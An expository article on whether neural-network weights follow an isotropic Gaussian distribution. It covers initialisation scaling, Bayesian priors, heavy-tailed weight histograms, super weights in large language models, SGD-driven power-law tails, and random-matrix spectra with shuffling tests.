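# The isotropic Gaussian weight assumption in neural-network theory

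## What the assumption says and the three roles it plays

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes until the function fits a set of examples. Mathematical work on neural networks very often assumes that the weights of each layer are independent random draws from a single Gaussian (normal) distribution centred on zero. This is the isotropic Gaussian weight assumption, where "isotropic" means that the distribution is the same in every direction in the space of possible weights. Theorists use it to describe a network before training, to express beliefs about the weights in Bayesian statistics, and as a baseline for comparing trained weights. Trained weights usually depart from the assumption, and how much that matters for a given result depends on which of these uses the result relies on.

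The simplest networks consist of fully connected layers. A layer receives n numbers z_1, …, z_n, and each of its units computes a weighted sum of them:

h_i = W_i1 z_1 + W_i2 z_2 + … + W_in z_n

The sum h_i is the unit's pre-activation, and the weights W_ij form the layer's weight matrix, with one row for each unit. Most networks also add a constant to each sum, which does not matter here. The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function to h_i, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The results are the inputs to the next layer. The number of units in a layer is its width.

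In this notation the assumption is

W_ij ~ N(0, σ²/n), independently for all i and j,

where n is the number of inputs to the layer and σ² may differ from one layer to another. The line contains four claims: the weights have mean zero, they are independent, they have equal variance within a layer, and their distribution has the Gaussian shape. Each can fail while the others hold.

A nonzero mean can be hard to see in the weights and still have a large effect on the pre-activation. With n = 1000, σ = 1 and all inputs equal to 1, the weights have a typical size of about 0.03 and the pre-activation has a standard deviation of 1. Adding 0.01 to every weight barely changes their histogram, but it shifts the pre-activation by 10.

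Independence fails when weights are correlated, as neighbouring weights often are in networks that process images. It can also fail when weights are uncorrelated. *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Lee, Ayed and colleagues, 2022) studies networks in which each unit has its own random variance, shared by all the weights that leave it. Any two of those weights are uncorrelated, but if one is very large in magnitude, the others probably are too. If the variances are instead fixed numbers that differ between units, the weights are independent and Gaussian, and only the claim of equal variance fails.

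Much ordinary software draws initial weights from non-Gaussian distributions. For example, the standard uniform initialisation in the PyTorch library draws weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. These weights are still i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), with mean zero and variance 1/(3n).

Training can break some of the four claims while leaving others roughly true. In *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025) trained the same small network 1000 times on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. An i.i.d. Gaussian described the weight matrices well before training but poorly afterwards. They then fitted a 13-parameter Gaussian, which allows nonzero means and correlations, to the simplest averages of the trained weights, and it predicted the more complicated averages well. So the trained weights were no longer independent,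 but their distribution was still roughly Gaussian. The matrices were only 10 by 10, though, and Hirst and Ramgoolam found specific departures from a Gaussian when they widened the layers.

### Rotation invariance

Write s² = σ²/n for the variance of one weight and list all N weights of a layer as a single vector w. Because the weights are independent, their joint density is the product of N Gaussian densities, which is proportional to

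exp(−(w_1² + w_2² + … + w_N²) / 2s²).

The density depends on w only through its length. Rotating a vector preserves its length, so rotation leaves the distribution unchanged. Independent uniform weights lack this property because their density is constant inside a cube, and most rotations do not map the cube to itself.

Conversely, if the components of a random vector are independent and rotations leave its distribution unchanged, the components must be Gaussian with mean zero and a common variance. John Herschel proved this in 1850, and James Clerk Maxwell used it ten years later for the velocities of gas molecules. In the proof, two independent components x and y each have density f, so their joint density is f(x)f(y), and rotation invariance makes it a function of x² + y² alone. So log f(x) + log f(y) depends only on x² + y², which is possible only if log f(x) is a constant plus a multiple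 of x², which makes f Gaussian. Independent weights with no preferred direction must therefore be Gaussian. Both conditions are necessary. For example, a vector drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere is rotation invariant, but its components are not independent.

The weight distribution has far more symmetry than the network does. Hirst and Ramgoolam describe how the symmetry is reduced in steps. The Gaussian density is unchanged by any rotation of the full list of weights. Respecting the division into inputs and outputs leaves only separate rotations of the two sides, which replace W by UWVᵀ. Once the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, the only one of these symmetries that generally remains is renumbering the hidden units. A rotation that mixes two units can turn a positive pre-activation into a negative one, which ReLU sets to zero. Training therefore need not preserve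 the weights' initial rotation invariance.

The assumption is popular largely because it is easy to calculate with. Sums of independent Gaussians are Gaussian, so for a fixed input every pre-activation in the first layer is exactly Gaussian at any width. Jointly Gaussian numbers that are uncorrelated are also independent. Because of rotation invariance, a theorist can replace any input vector with one of the same length along the first axis without changing the distribution of the layer's pre-activations. Wick's theorem, one of the basic tools in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (Ringel, Rubin and colleagues, 2025), reduces the average of any product of zero-mean Gaussians to averages of pairs, for example E[abcd] = E[ab]E[cd] + E[ac]E[bd] + E[ad]E[bc]. The assumption also has only one free number per layer, whereas a general Gaussian over a 10 by 10 matrix has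 100 means and 5050 variances and covariances. These are good reasons to begin with the assumption, but they are not evidence that it holds for a particular network.

### Why the variance is divided by n

For a fixed input, the variance of a pre-activation is the sum of n contributions:

Var(h_i) = (σ²/n)(z_1² + … + z_n²) = σ² × (the average of z_j²).

The factor 1/n makes the size of the pre-activation depend on the typical size of the inputs, not their number. If every weight had variance 1 instead, a unit with 1000 inputs of size 1 would have a pre-activation of about 32, and one with a million such inputs about 1000. If the variance shrank faster than 1/n, the signal would fade as the layer grew. Ringel and colleagues describe a variance of 1/n as a common way to initialise networks. Lee and colleagues give a more general requirement, that the variances of the weights entering a unit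 should add up to a finite total as the width grows.

The constant σ² then controls how the mean square of the signal changes from layer to layer. ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero and so halves its mean square. With σ² = 1, fifty ReLU layers would shrink the signal's mean square by a factor of 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵. Setting σ² = 2, known as He initialisation, cancels this loss.

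The same scaling keeps the singular values of a matrix from growing as the matrix gets larger in fixed proportions. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along a particular set of perpendicular directions. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) derives that, for a large matrix with M rows, N columns and weight variance σ²/N, the largest singular value is close to σ(1 + √(M/N)). For a square matrix this is 2σ, whether the matrix has a thousand columns or a million.

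### The distribution at initialisation

Before training, a program fills the weight matrices with random numbers. At this stage, the assumption describes the initialization code, so anyone can check it by reading that code. It holds if the programmer chose Gaussian initialization. With uniform initialization, the weights are not Gaussian, but the other three claims still hold.

A theorem about randomly initialised networks, such as the result that a very wide one behaves like a Gaussian process (a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian), remains true whatever the weights look like after training. Applying the theorem to a trained network requires a separate argument that training preserves the relevant property, and measurements of trained weights are direct evidence of whether it does.

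### The Bayesian prior

In Bayesian statistics one begins with a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, the prior, and uses the data to turn it into a posterior. For a neural network the unknowns are the weights. Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, call the isotropic Gaussian the de facto standard prior. Its connection with ordinary training takes two lines. If each weight has prior variance τ², then

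log p(w) = −(w_1² + … + w_N²) / 2τ² + constant,

−log p(w | data) = L(w) + λ(w_1² + … + w_N²) + constant, with λ = 1/(2τ²).

Here L(w) is the negative log-probability of the data given the weights, which is the usual training loss. The added term is an L2 penalty, also called weight decay because it pulls weights towards zero. Minimising the penalised loss therefore finds the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior, known as the "maximum a posteriori" estimate (see, for example, the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Other penalties correspond to other priors. Williams (1994), in *Bayesian Regularisation and Pruning using a Laplace Prior*, argued for a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which corresponds to a Laplace prior, with a sharper peak and longer tails than a Gaussian.

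The equivalence between weight decay and a Gaussian prior concerns only the peak of the posterior. A Gaussian prior over N weights has its highest density at zero, but a typical draw from it has length close to τ√N, so using weight decay does not commit an engineer to the belief that good weights look like Gaussian draws. A prior variance of σ²/n implies a penalty of n/(2σ²) on each squared weight, which is stronger in layers with more inputs, so a single decay rate for the whole network does not match this prior. In early experiments reported in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay ranked networks by their Bayesian "evidence", the probability that a model assigns to the observed data. The ranking agreed closely with test error, but the agreement became much poorer when he forced all weights to decay at the same rate.

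The weights of one trained network cannot be evidence against the prior on their own, because a prior describes a whole range of possible weights. But if the model is right, the posterior averaged over all the data sets the model would generate equals the prior. A departure from the prior that recurs across many tasks is therefore a reason to doubt it, although real image collections are not generated by any such model. Fortuin and colleagues reasoned similarly. They trained networks by stochastic gradient descent with no weight penalty, so that no prior would mask the pattern in the weights. They treated strong departures from the isotropic Gaussian as hints for a better prior, then tested the new priors by how well the resulting networks predicted. Those tests are stronger evidence than the weight histograms that prompted them. Neal (1994) had already pointed out that a prior over weights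 has no direct meaning in such networks, and that what matters is the prior over functions that it implies.

Histograms that do match the prior are even weaker evidence, because in a large enough network a Gaussian histogram of weights from the posterior mostly reproduces the prior that was assumed. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, show this with a toy network that multiplies its input by β = w_11 w_21 + … + w_1M w_2M. The data can determine only β. The 2M weights are otherwise almost free, and where the data don't constrain them the posterior keeps the shape of the prior. The covariance between a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weight is only β/M, so with many hidden units each weight on its own looks like a draw from the prior. They call this prior conformity. They also drew as many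 as ten million posterior samples from deeper networks. Individual weights in the middle layers resembled the Gaussian prior, while those in the first and last layers often did not. Even in a network large enough to show the effect, the correlations between weights had a rich structure.

### The reference for a matrix without learned structure

The third use is to judge which features of a trained weight matrix could have arisen by chance, by comparing it with a purely random matrix. The usual basis for comparison is the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the distribution of singular values for a large matrix with i.i.d. entries of finite variance and has a sharp upper edge. Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, count a singular value as an outlier when it exceeds that edge by more than the random fluctuation expected at finite size, and they interpret such outliers as information that the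 layer has learned. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* splits a trained matrix into a random part and a structured part with few independent directions, and presents the split as a modelling device rather than a literal description of trained networks.

When the assumption plays this role, researchers want to measure departures from it, so finding one does not refute its use. But a departure does not always reflect learned structure. A small nonzero mean or a few very large entries can produce an outlier even if training has produced no interesting structure. A researcher can check for both by shuffling the entries at random, which keeps their histogram but destroys their arrangement. An outlier that survives the shuffle does not come from how the weights are arranged.

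A good fit to the law is also no evidence that the weights have a Gaussian shape. The law depends on the distribution of the entries only through its variance, a property mathematicians call universality, so uniform weights obey it as well as Gaussian ones do. The reference role requires only that the weights be independent, with mean zero and a common variance.

### Two meanings of "heavy-tailed"

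Reports on trained networks often describe the weights as heavy-tailed, and the phrase has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

Heavy-tailed entries are individual weights that take extreme values more often than Gaussian weights of the same variance would. In a layer with a million Gaussian weights, about 0.6 are expected to lie more than five standard deviations from zero. If the weights follow a Laplace distribution with the same variance, the expected number is about 850. Fortuin and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" in this broad sense. Others reserve it for distributions whose tails fall off as a power law, such as the Pareto distribution, which produce far larger extremes.

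In a heavy-tailed spectrum, the number of large singular values falls off slowly, roughly as a power law. Such a spectrum can arise even when every entry of the matrix is Gaussian with the same variance. One example is the product of an i.i.d. Gaussian matrix and a fixed matrix that stretches different directions by amounts that follow a power law, where each direction spreads evenly over all the columns. The entries of the product are still exactly Gaussian with equal variance, but those within a row are correlated, and the large singular values follow a power law.

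Very heavy-tailed entries can also produce a heavy-tailed spectrum without any correlation, as in i.i.d. Pareto matrices. Martin and Hinrichs model trained layers with such matrices, but stress that real weights do not look like Pareto draws and nearly always fit a Laplace distribution. Laplace entries have finite variance, so a large matrix of independent Laplace weights obeys the Marchenko–Pastur law, just as a Gaussian one does. If a trained layer has Laplace-like weights and a power-law spectrum, the spectrum must therefore come from dependence between the weights.

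## How individual trained weights are distributed

A histogram of a trained layer's weights is the most direct check of whether they have zero mean and a Gaussian distribution. It shows how many weights take each value, but not where they are in the matrix.

Two measures of how heavy a distribution's tails are recur in this work. The kurtosis of a set of weights is the average fourth power of their distance from the mean, divided by the square of their variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian of any variance and 6 for a Laplace distribution. The other measure is the number of degrees of freedom of a fitted Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped family whose tails are heavy when this number is small and approach those of a Gaussian as it grows.

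### Small image networks

Fortuin and colleagues trained networks without a weight penalty and looked first at two small ones for the MNIST digits. One was fully connected, with 100 units in each hidden layer. The other was convolutional, meaning it applied small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in an image. In both, the trained weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution matched those tails reasonably well.

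They then trained a ResNet-20, a deeper convolutional network, on the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 and fitted a Student-t distribution to each layer's weights. The degrees of freedom were small in the early layers and much larger in the later ones, where the weights were close to Gaussian. So even among these small networks, how close the weights were to Gaussian depended on the architecture and the layer's depth.

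Fortuin and colleagues suggest that early filters respond to a small part of their input, so they have a few large weights inside that part and many near zero outside it. Later filters respond to larger regions, so this contrast is weaker. The researchers consider this explanation plausible but did not test it.

The heavy tails may come from unequal variances rather than a non-Gaussian shape. Suppose that half the weights in a layer are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the other half are Gaussian with standard deviation 2, all with mean zero. The combined histogram has a kurtosis of 3 × (1 + 16)/2 ÷ 2.5², or about 4.1, compared with 3 for a single Gaussian. The Student-t distribution is also a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. A heavy-tailed histogram therefore rules out identically distributed Gaussian weights, but it doesn't show whether the equal-variance assumption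 or the Gaussian assumption has failed.

### Large pretrained models

In *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, Si, Jiang and Shen (2025) examined nine pretrained models for language, images or both, and concluded that the weights are i.i.d. and follow a Gaussian distribution.

For each matrix, Si and colleagues discarded every weight more than three standard deviations from the mean and computed the kurtosis of the rest. Such a cut is reasonable because, in a matrix of ten million weights, a single weight 100 standard deviations from zero adds about 10 to the kurtosis. But the cut also changes the kurtosis of a Gaussian, and they compared their results with 3, the value for a Gaussian without a cut.

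The right value follows from the Gaussian density φ. Take a standard Gaussian and keep only the values between −c and c. If P is the share kept, the remaining values have

second moment = 1 − 2cφ(c)/P,

fourth moment = 3 − 2(c³ + 3c)φ(c)/P.

For c = 3, φ(c) is 0.00443 and P is 0.9973. The second moment is 0.973, the fourth is 2.680, and the kurtosis is 2.680/0.973² = 2.83. For a Laplace distribution, the same cutoff keeps 98.56% of the weights and gives a kurtosis of 3.91. In the table, the averages reported by Si and colleagues appear between these two benchmarks.

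| Weights | Share kept | Kurtosis after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian | 99.73% | 2.83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 99.73% | 2.83 |
| LLaMA-7B | 99.51% | 3.02 |
| Vicuna-13B | 99.49% | 3.06 |
| Ovis1.6 | 99.40% | 3.10 |
| SigLip | 99.39% | 3.12 |
| Idefics3-8B | 99.39% | 3.12 |
| SAM-h | 99.26% | 3.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.36% | 3.27 |
| ConvNeXt-xlarge | 99.18% | 3.33 |
| Exact Laplace | 98.56% | 3.91 |

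Eight of the nine models have slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian on both measures. LLaMA-7B's kurtosis of 3.02 is higher than a Gaussian's after the cut, though close to the 3 of an uncut Gaussian. The model has 0.49% of its weights beyond three standard deviations, nearly twice the Gaussian share of 0.27% and about the same as a Student-t distribution with 20 degrees of freedom. ConvNeXt-xlarge's share of 0.82% corresponds to between 8 and 10 degrees of freedom.

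The ninth model, LLaVA-NeXT, matches the Gaussian to every reported digit. The standard deviation of its kurtosis across matrices is 0.00, compared with 0.22 to 1.32 for the other models. Freshly drawn random numbers would give the same result. One mundane explanation is that the software never loaded the trained values into the matrices that were analyzed. The table can't show whether this happened, but the possibility makes this row weak evidence about trained weights.

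The measurements support two of the four claims fairly well. The means were within 0.00001 of zero, and the histograms were symmetric. The distribution is nearly Gaussian in the middle but has more large weights than a Gaussian would.

*Learning from Students* (2024), a study of number formats for compressing models, fitted Gaussian and Student-t distributions to the weights of language models and image networks. The Student-t, which has heavier tails, fitted better at both small and large values, usually with single-digit degrees of freedom, although FLAN-T5 was an exception. A Gaussian narrow enough to match the central peak missed the large weights.

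The newest measurements separate the parts of a model. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, studied 12 language models, all of them transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which uses "query" and "key" matrices to decide how much each word draws on the others, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Ding fitted the weight magnitudes in each matrix with a Weibull distribution,

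P(|w| > t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k),

where λ sets the scale and k the shape. The magnitudes of Laplace weights have k = 1 exactly. Gaussian magnitudes do not follow a Weibull distribution exactly, but Ding's procedure, which fits only the middle 80% of them, gives k of about 1.205.

The feed-forward matrices stayed very close to the Gaussian value, with a median k between 1.186 and 1.204 in all 12 models, which ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights. The query and key matrices departed from it. Their median k was 1.10 to 1.16 in LLaMA-3, Mistral and the Qwen models, and 0.76 to 0.99 in the two OLMo models, below even the Laplace value. The OLMo models give every attention head its own keys, while LLaMA-3, Mistral and the Qwen models share keys between heads. Ding notes this association, but the models differ in many other ways. The Weibull distribution also fits the OLMo query and key matrices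 less convincingly, so their k is better read as a measure of departure from the Gaussian than as a description of the shape.

Ding's data also show that pooling weights can create a departure from the Gaussian. In the Pythia models, each matrix has k close to 1.205 before training. When Ding pooled three kinds of matrix from Pythia-70m after a single training step, k fell to 1.153, because the three kinds start with different variances. Histograms of whole models can mislead in the same way. In *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight*, Ye, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that the standard deviation differs considerably between types of matrix in LLaMA, Qwen and SmolLM2 models. They describe the weights of each type as normal, but they assumed this more than they tested it. They plotted 2000 weights per type, and a Gaussian sample of that size has only about five values beyond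 three standard deviations, too few to test the tails well.

The isotropic Gaussian assumption allows the variance to differ between matrices but not within one. Ding found unequal variances within single matrices in the early feed-forward layers of the larger Qwen models, where some matrices contain a second population of unusually small weights. In the block Ding examined directly, much of this population came from channels whose weights were all small.

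### Why a Gaussian histogram does not show independence

Si and colleagues argue that the weights are i.i.d. They start from earlier work suggesting that the entries of a weight matrix are asymptotically independent, then reason that independent weights with a Gaussian overall histogram must all share one Gaussian distribution. Independence is therefore a premise of their argument, and the histograms provide no evidence for it.

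Rearranging the entries of a weight matrix leaves their histogram unchanged, but it can turn a matrix that the isotropic Gaussian assumption describes well into one that it describes very poorly. For example, suppose a 1000 by 1000 matrix of independent Gaussian weights with variance 1/1000 is sorted so that the largest thousand entries fill the first row. If every input equals 1, the first unit's pre-activation is about 106 after sorting, compared with a typical size of 1 before.

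Independent weights also need not be identically distributed. For example, independent weights could each have the magnitude of a Gaussian draw but always be positive in odd rows and negative in even rows. The overall histogram is exactly Gaussian, but no single weight has a Gaussian distribution.

Si and colleagues replaced the weights of DeBERTaV3-base, a language model, with Gaussian noise and trained only the standard deviation of each matrix. The model's average score on a set of language tasks was 45, compared with 88 when they trained all the weights. They attributed the low score to the outliers they had removed. That may be part of the cause, but the noise also lacks the arrangement of the trained weights, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

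Weights can have a Gaussian histogram even after training has changed them substantially. Ding compared five Pythia models with their initial weights. The feed-forward weights had moved far from their initial values and, taken as one long vector, pointed in a very different direction, but their histogram kept almost the same shape.

### Super weights

Ding's fits deliberately exclude the largest weights, so Ding examined those separately in the eight models with layer-by-layer weights available. In a Gaussian matrix of ten million entries, the largest magnitude is about twice the 99th percentile. In these models, the median ratio across layers ranged from 6.6 to 27.7, and the ratio reached 107 in one layer of OLMo-1-7B. In Pythia-70m, the tail looked ordinary after one training step. By step 5000, an isolated weight of about 1.0 had appeared, 9.8 times the 99th percentile, and by the end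 of training the largest weight was 1.2. Only one or a few weights in each matrix were this far from the rest.

A few large weights can matter far more than others of similar size. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight of Llama-7B to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, rose from 5.7 to 1211. When they removed the 7000 other largest weights, some of them larger than this one, accuracy fell only to 69% and perplexity rose to 6.1. Most of the models they examined had no more than three of these "super weights", as they named them, and the most they found was six, in Phi-3-mini.

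All the super weights they found lie in a matrix that maps the feed-forward part's internal units back to the main signal, usually in an early layer. The mechanism has three steps:

1. One internal unit produces an unusually large value.
2. The super weight multiplies that value, and the product dominates the sum that forms one pre-activation.
3. Skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, carry the resulting huge value through all later layers.

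Removing the super weight shrank this value by 75% and made the model favour common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the model without the weight ranked "the" first, at 9%. Restoring the value but not the weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the value accounts for only part of the effect.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. The paper also tested whether the positions depend on the input, and found that the same nine weights of OLMo-1B produced the largest activations in all 1000 text samples.

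Size alone does not identify a super weight, however. Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights from each of five further models and saw no measurable effect. The largest weights in one of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were about 1.2, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. The five models may still have super weights, because Subramanian and colleagues did not search them using Yu and colleagues' method, which traces spikes in the activations.

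Under the isotropic Gaussian assumption, all positions in a matrix are interchangeable, and each weight contributes only a small share of a pre-activation's variance. Super weights violate both conditions. They are too few to show up in a histogram, and a cutoff at three standard deviations removes them.

### How training can produce heavy tails

Even simple training on well-behaved data can produce heavy-tailed weights when it uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss on a few randomly chosen examples. The explanation for the heavy tails rests on a result that the mathematician Harry Kesten published in 1973 about quantities repeatedly multiplied by random factors.

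Consider a model with one weight w that predicts a number y from an input a as aw. The loss on one example is (aw − y)²/2, and a step of size η changes the weight to

w_new = w − ηa(aw − y) = (1 − ηa²)w + ηay.

Each step multiplies the old weight w by M = 1 − ηa² and adds q = ηay. M is random because a differs from example to example. If M were instead a constant smaller than 1 and q were Gaussian, w would settle into a Gaussian distribution.

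Suppose each training step multiplies the weight by M = 1 − ηa², where the input a is a standard Gaussian and the learning rate η is 2/3. M averages 1/3, so a typical step shrinks the weight. But about one step in 12 has |a| > √3, which makes |M| > 1 and enlarges the weight. An input of 3, for example, multiplies it by −5. The probability of a run of enlarging steps falls exponentially with the run's length, while the size of the weight grows exponentially, so the weight's distribution has a power-law tail.

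The exponent follows from a short argument. Suppose that after many steps P(|w| > t) is close to c/t^α for large t. When w is very large, the added term q hardly matters, so one more step multiplies w by M. The new weight exceeds t when the old one exceeded t/|M|, which has probability c|M|^α/t^α. Averaging over M must return the probability we started with, so

E[|M|^α] = 1.

For α = 2, this condition becomes 1 − 2η + 3η² = 1, which gives η = 2/3. At or above that step size, the weight has infinite variance, even though the inputs are Gaussian. With smaller steps, the tail is lighter but still a power law. At η ≈ 0.38, for example, α = 4, so the variance is finite but the kurtosis is infinite.

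Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, proved the general version for linear regression. With d weights, b examples per step and Gaussian inputs of variance σ², where σ² now refers to the data, the variance becomes infinite at the step size

η = 2b / (σ²(d + b + 1)).

With 100 weights, one example per step and σ² = 1, the threshold is only about 0.02. Larger steps, smaller batches and more weights make the tails heavier. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, extended the argument to a wider class of models and training algorithms. They also showed that heavy tails can arise with non-Gaussian and even bounded inputs, as long as the random factor sometimes enlarges the weights.

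Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and their estimates of α fell as the ratio of step size to batch size rose. In an 11-layer convolutional network, the pattern held for layers 2 to 8, but layers 1, 9 and 10 looked Gaussian. These estimates are less certain than the theorem because the method treats all the weights in a layer as independent draws from one distribution.

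The theory's recursion describes how the weights vary over time or over many repeated runs, whereas a histogram shows many weights at one moment of one run. In the regression model, one unusual example enlarges the whole weight vector at once, so its entries can still look Gaussian, only with a larger common variance. The theory also assumes a constant step size, but engineers usually reduce the step size towards the end of training, which should thin the tails.

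The main objection is empirical. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), two of whom had developed the general theory, report in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* that the singular values of large trained models are heavy-tailed but the individual weights are not. They add that the Kesten effect seems to appear mainly when training is chaotic. By "heavy-tailed" they mean a power law, so Laplace-like weights do not contradict them. The Student-t distributions fitted in *Learning from Students* do have power-law tails, but the bulk of the weights largely determines such a fit, so it is weak evidence about the extreme tail. Most of the fitted degrees of freedom are also well above 2, the threshold for infinite variance.

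The training algorithm may be part of the reason. When Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues replaced SGD with RMSProp, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, most of their estimates of α returned to about 2, the Gaussian value in their method. Developers usually train large language models with Adam, which rescales its steps in a similar way. But Hodgkinson and Mahoney's theory still allows power laws under Adam.

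The Kesten explanation also fits super weights poorly. A power law would produce weights throughout the range between the bulk and the largest weight, but Ding found isolated outliers. The recursion produces temporary extremes, because a typical step shrinks a large weight. By contrast, Yu and colleagues found that super weights in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B were at the same positions before and after instruction tuning.

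## Correlations and singular values in trained weight matrices

The singular values of a matrix depend on how its entries are arranged, unlike a histogram of those entries. A large trained matrix whose singular values depart from the Marchenko–Pastur law must violate at least one of the law's assumptions.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Take a matrix with M rows and N columns, where M is at most N, and let its entries be independent with mean zero and variance σ²/N. Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur showed in 1967 that, as M and N grow in fixed proportion, the histogram of the M singular values ν approaches the density

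p(ν) = (N/M) √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (πσ²ν)

between the edges

ν₋ = σ(1 − √(M/N)) and ν₊ = σ(1 + √(M/N)).

Outside the edges the density is zero.

For a square matrix with σ = 1, the edges are 0 and 2, and the density simplifies to √(4 − ν²)/π, a quarter-circle shape. A 1000 by 1000 matrix with entry variance 1/1000 follows this curve closely, and its largest singular value usually lies within about 0.02 of 2. A matrix with four times as many columns as rows has edges at 0.5 and 1.5, so all its singular values stay well away from zero. A trained rectangular matrix can therefore have outliers below the lower edge as well as above the upper one.

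### How tiny changes to the weights produce an outlier

Suppose training adds the matrix 3uvᵀ to the 1000 by 1000 random matrix, where u and v are unit vectors. The added matrix has rank one and strength 3. It multiplies the input's component along v by 3 and outputs the result in the direction u.

If every entry of u and v is 1/√1000 or −1/√1000, the addition moves each weight up or down by 0.003, about a tenth of the weights' standard deviation of 0.032. The sum of the squared weights rises from about 1000 to 1009. The kurtosis falls from 3 to 2.9998, whereas chance alone moves the kurtosis of a million Gaussian weights by about 0.005. The change would not be visible in a histogram.

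The singular values reveal it clearly. The random matrix maps v to a vector of length about 1, as it does any fixed vector of length 1, and the added matrix maps v to 3u. The two results are nearly perpendicular, so their sum has length about √(3² + 1²) = 3.16. An input tilted slightly away from v does a little better, and the largest singular value is

3 + 1/3 ≈ 3.33.

The other 999 singular values still follow the quarter circle and end near 2.

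The effect on the network is large too. For an input whose entries are all 1 or −1, with the same signs as v, the random weights give each unit a pre-activation with a typical size of 1, while the added weights contribute 3 or −3. This contribution is large because all 1000 tiny shifts in a unit's weights change its pre-activation in the same direction.

Adding a rank-one matrix of strength θ to a square matrix with σ = 1 produces an outlier singular value at θ + 1/θ if θ is greater than 1. Otherwise, the largest singular value stays at the edge, which is 2. In 2005, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved that such a threshold exists for covariance matrices. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) uses this kind of threshold to decide which directions of a network's activations to keep when compressing the network.

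A weight matrix can contain learned structure even if its spectrum has no outliers. For example, a rank-one addition of strength 0.9 produces no outlier, but for an input aligned with its right singular vector, it contributes almost as much to each pre-activation as all the random weights together.

### The shuffling test

Someone who examines a trained matrix needs a reference with the same histogram but no learned arrangement. The shuffling test makes one from the matrix itself:

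1. Compute the singular values of the trained matrix.
2. Move all its entries to random positions.
3. Compute the singular values again, and compare them with the original ones and with a fitted Marchenko–Pastur curve.

In the rank-one example, shuffling scatters the small shifts so they no longer match any pair of patterns. The largest singular value falls from 3.33 to about 2.01.

Any clear difference between the spectra before and after shuffling must come from the arrangement of the entries. Correlation between weights is the usual explanation, but unequal variance has a similar effect. If half the rows have larger weights than the rest, the spectrum departs from the Marchenko–Pastur law even when all the weights are independent. Shuffling removes this departure by spreading the larger weights across all the rows.

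The shuffled spectrum, by contrast, depends only on the values of the entries. If they have mean zero and are not too heavy-tailed, it follows the law. A single huge weight can prevent this, because a matrix with one nonzero entry of size a is a rank-one matrix of strength a. To produce an outlier in the 1000 by 1000 example, that weight must exceed 1, or about 32 standard deviations. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, it must exceed 64 standard deviations. A nonzero mean is much easier to detect. Adding μ to every weight of the 1000 by 1000 matrix adds a rank-one matrix of strength 1000μ, so a mean of 3% of a standard deviation is enough to reach the threshold.

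| Weights of a large matrix | Histogram | Spectrum | Spectrum after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian | Gaussian | Marchenko–Pastur | Marchenko–Pastur |
| Independent Laplace | Heavier tails | Marchenko–Pastur | Marchenko–Pastur |
| Independent Pareto, infinite variance | Power-law tails | Heavy-tailed | Heavy-tailed |
| Strongly correlated Gaussian | Gaussian | Outliers or a heavy tail | Marchenko–Pastur |
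| Independent Gaussian, larger in some rows | Heavier tails | Departs from the law | Marchenko–Pastur |
| Independent Gaussian plus one huge weight | Gaussian with one extreme value | One outlier | One outlier |

Martin and Hinrichs show that the spectrum of a typical layer in a modern network is strongly heavy-tailed, but follows the Marchenko–Pastur law after the weights are shuffled. This confirms that the heavy tail comes from the arrangement of the weights.

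Shuffling does not always restore the law. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small network on 1000 MNIST images for up to ten million steps. Its accuracy on new images rose late in training and then collapsed. Before the rise, the cumulative distribution of the first layer's shuffled spectrum differed from the fitted law by at most 0.012. After the collapse, the largest difference was 0.304 and nine outliers had appeared.

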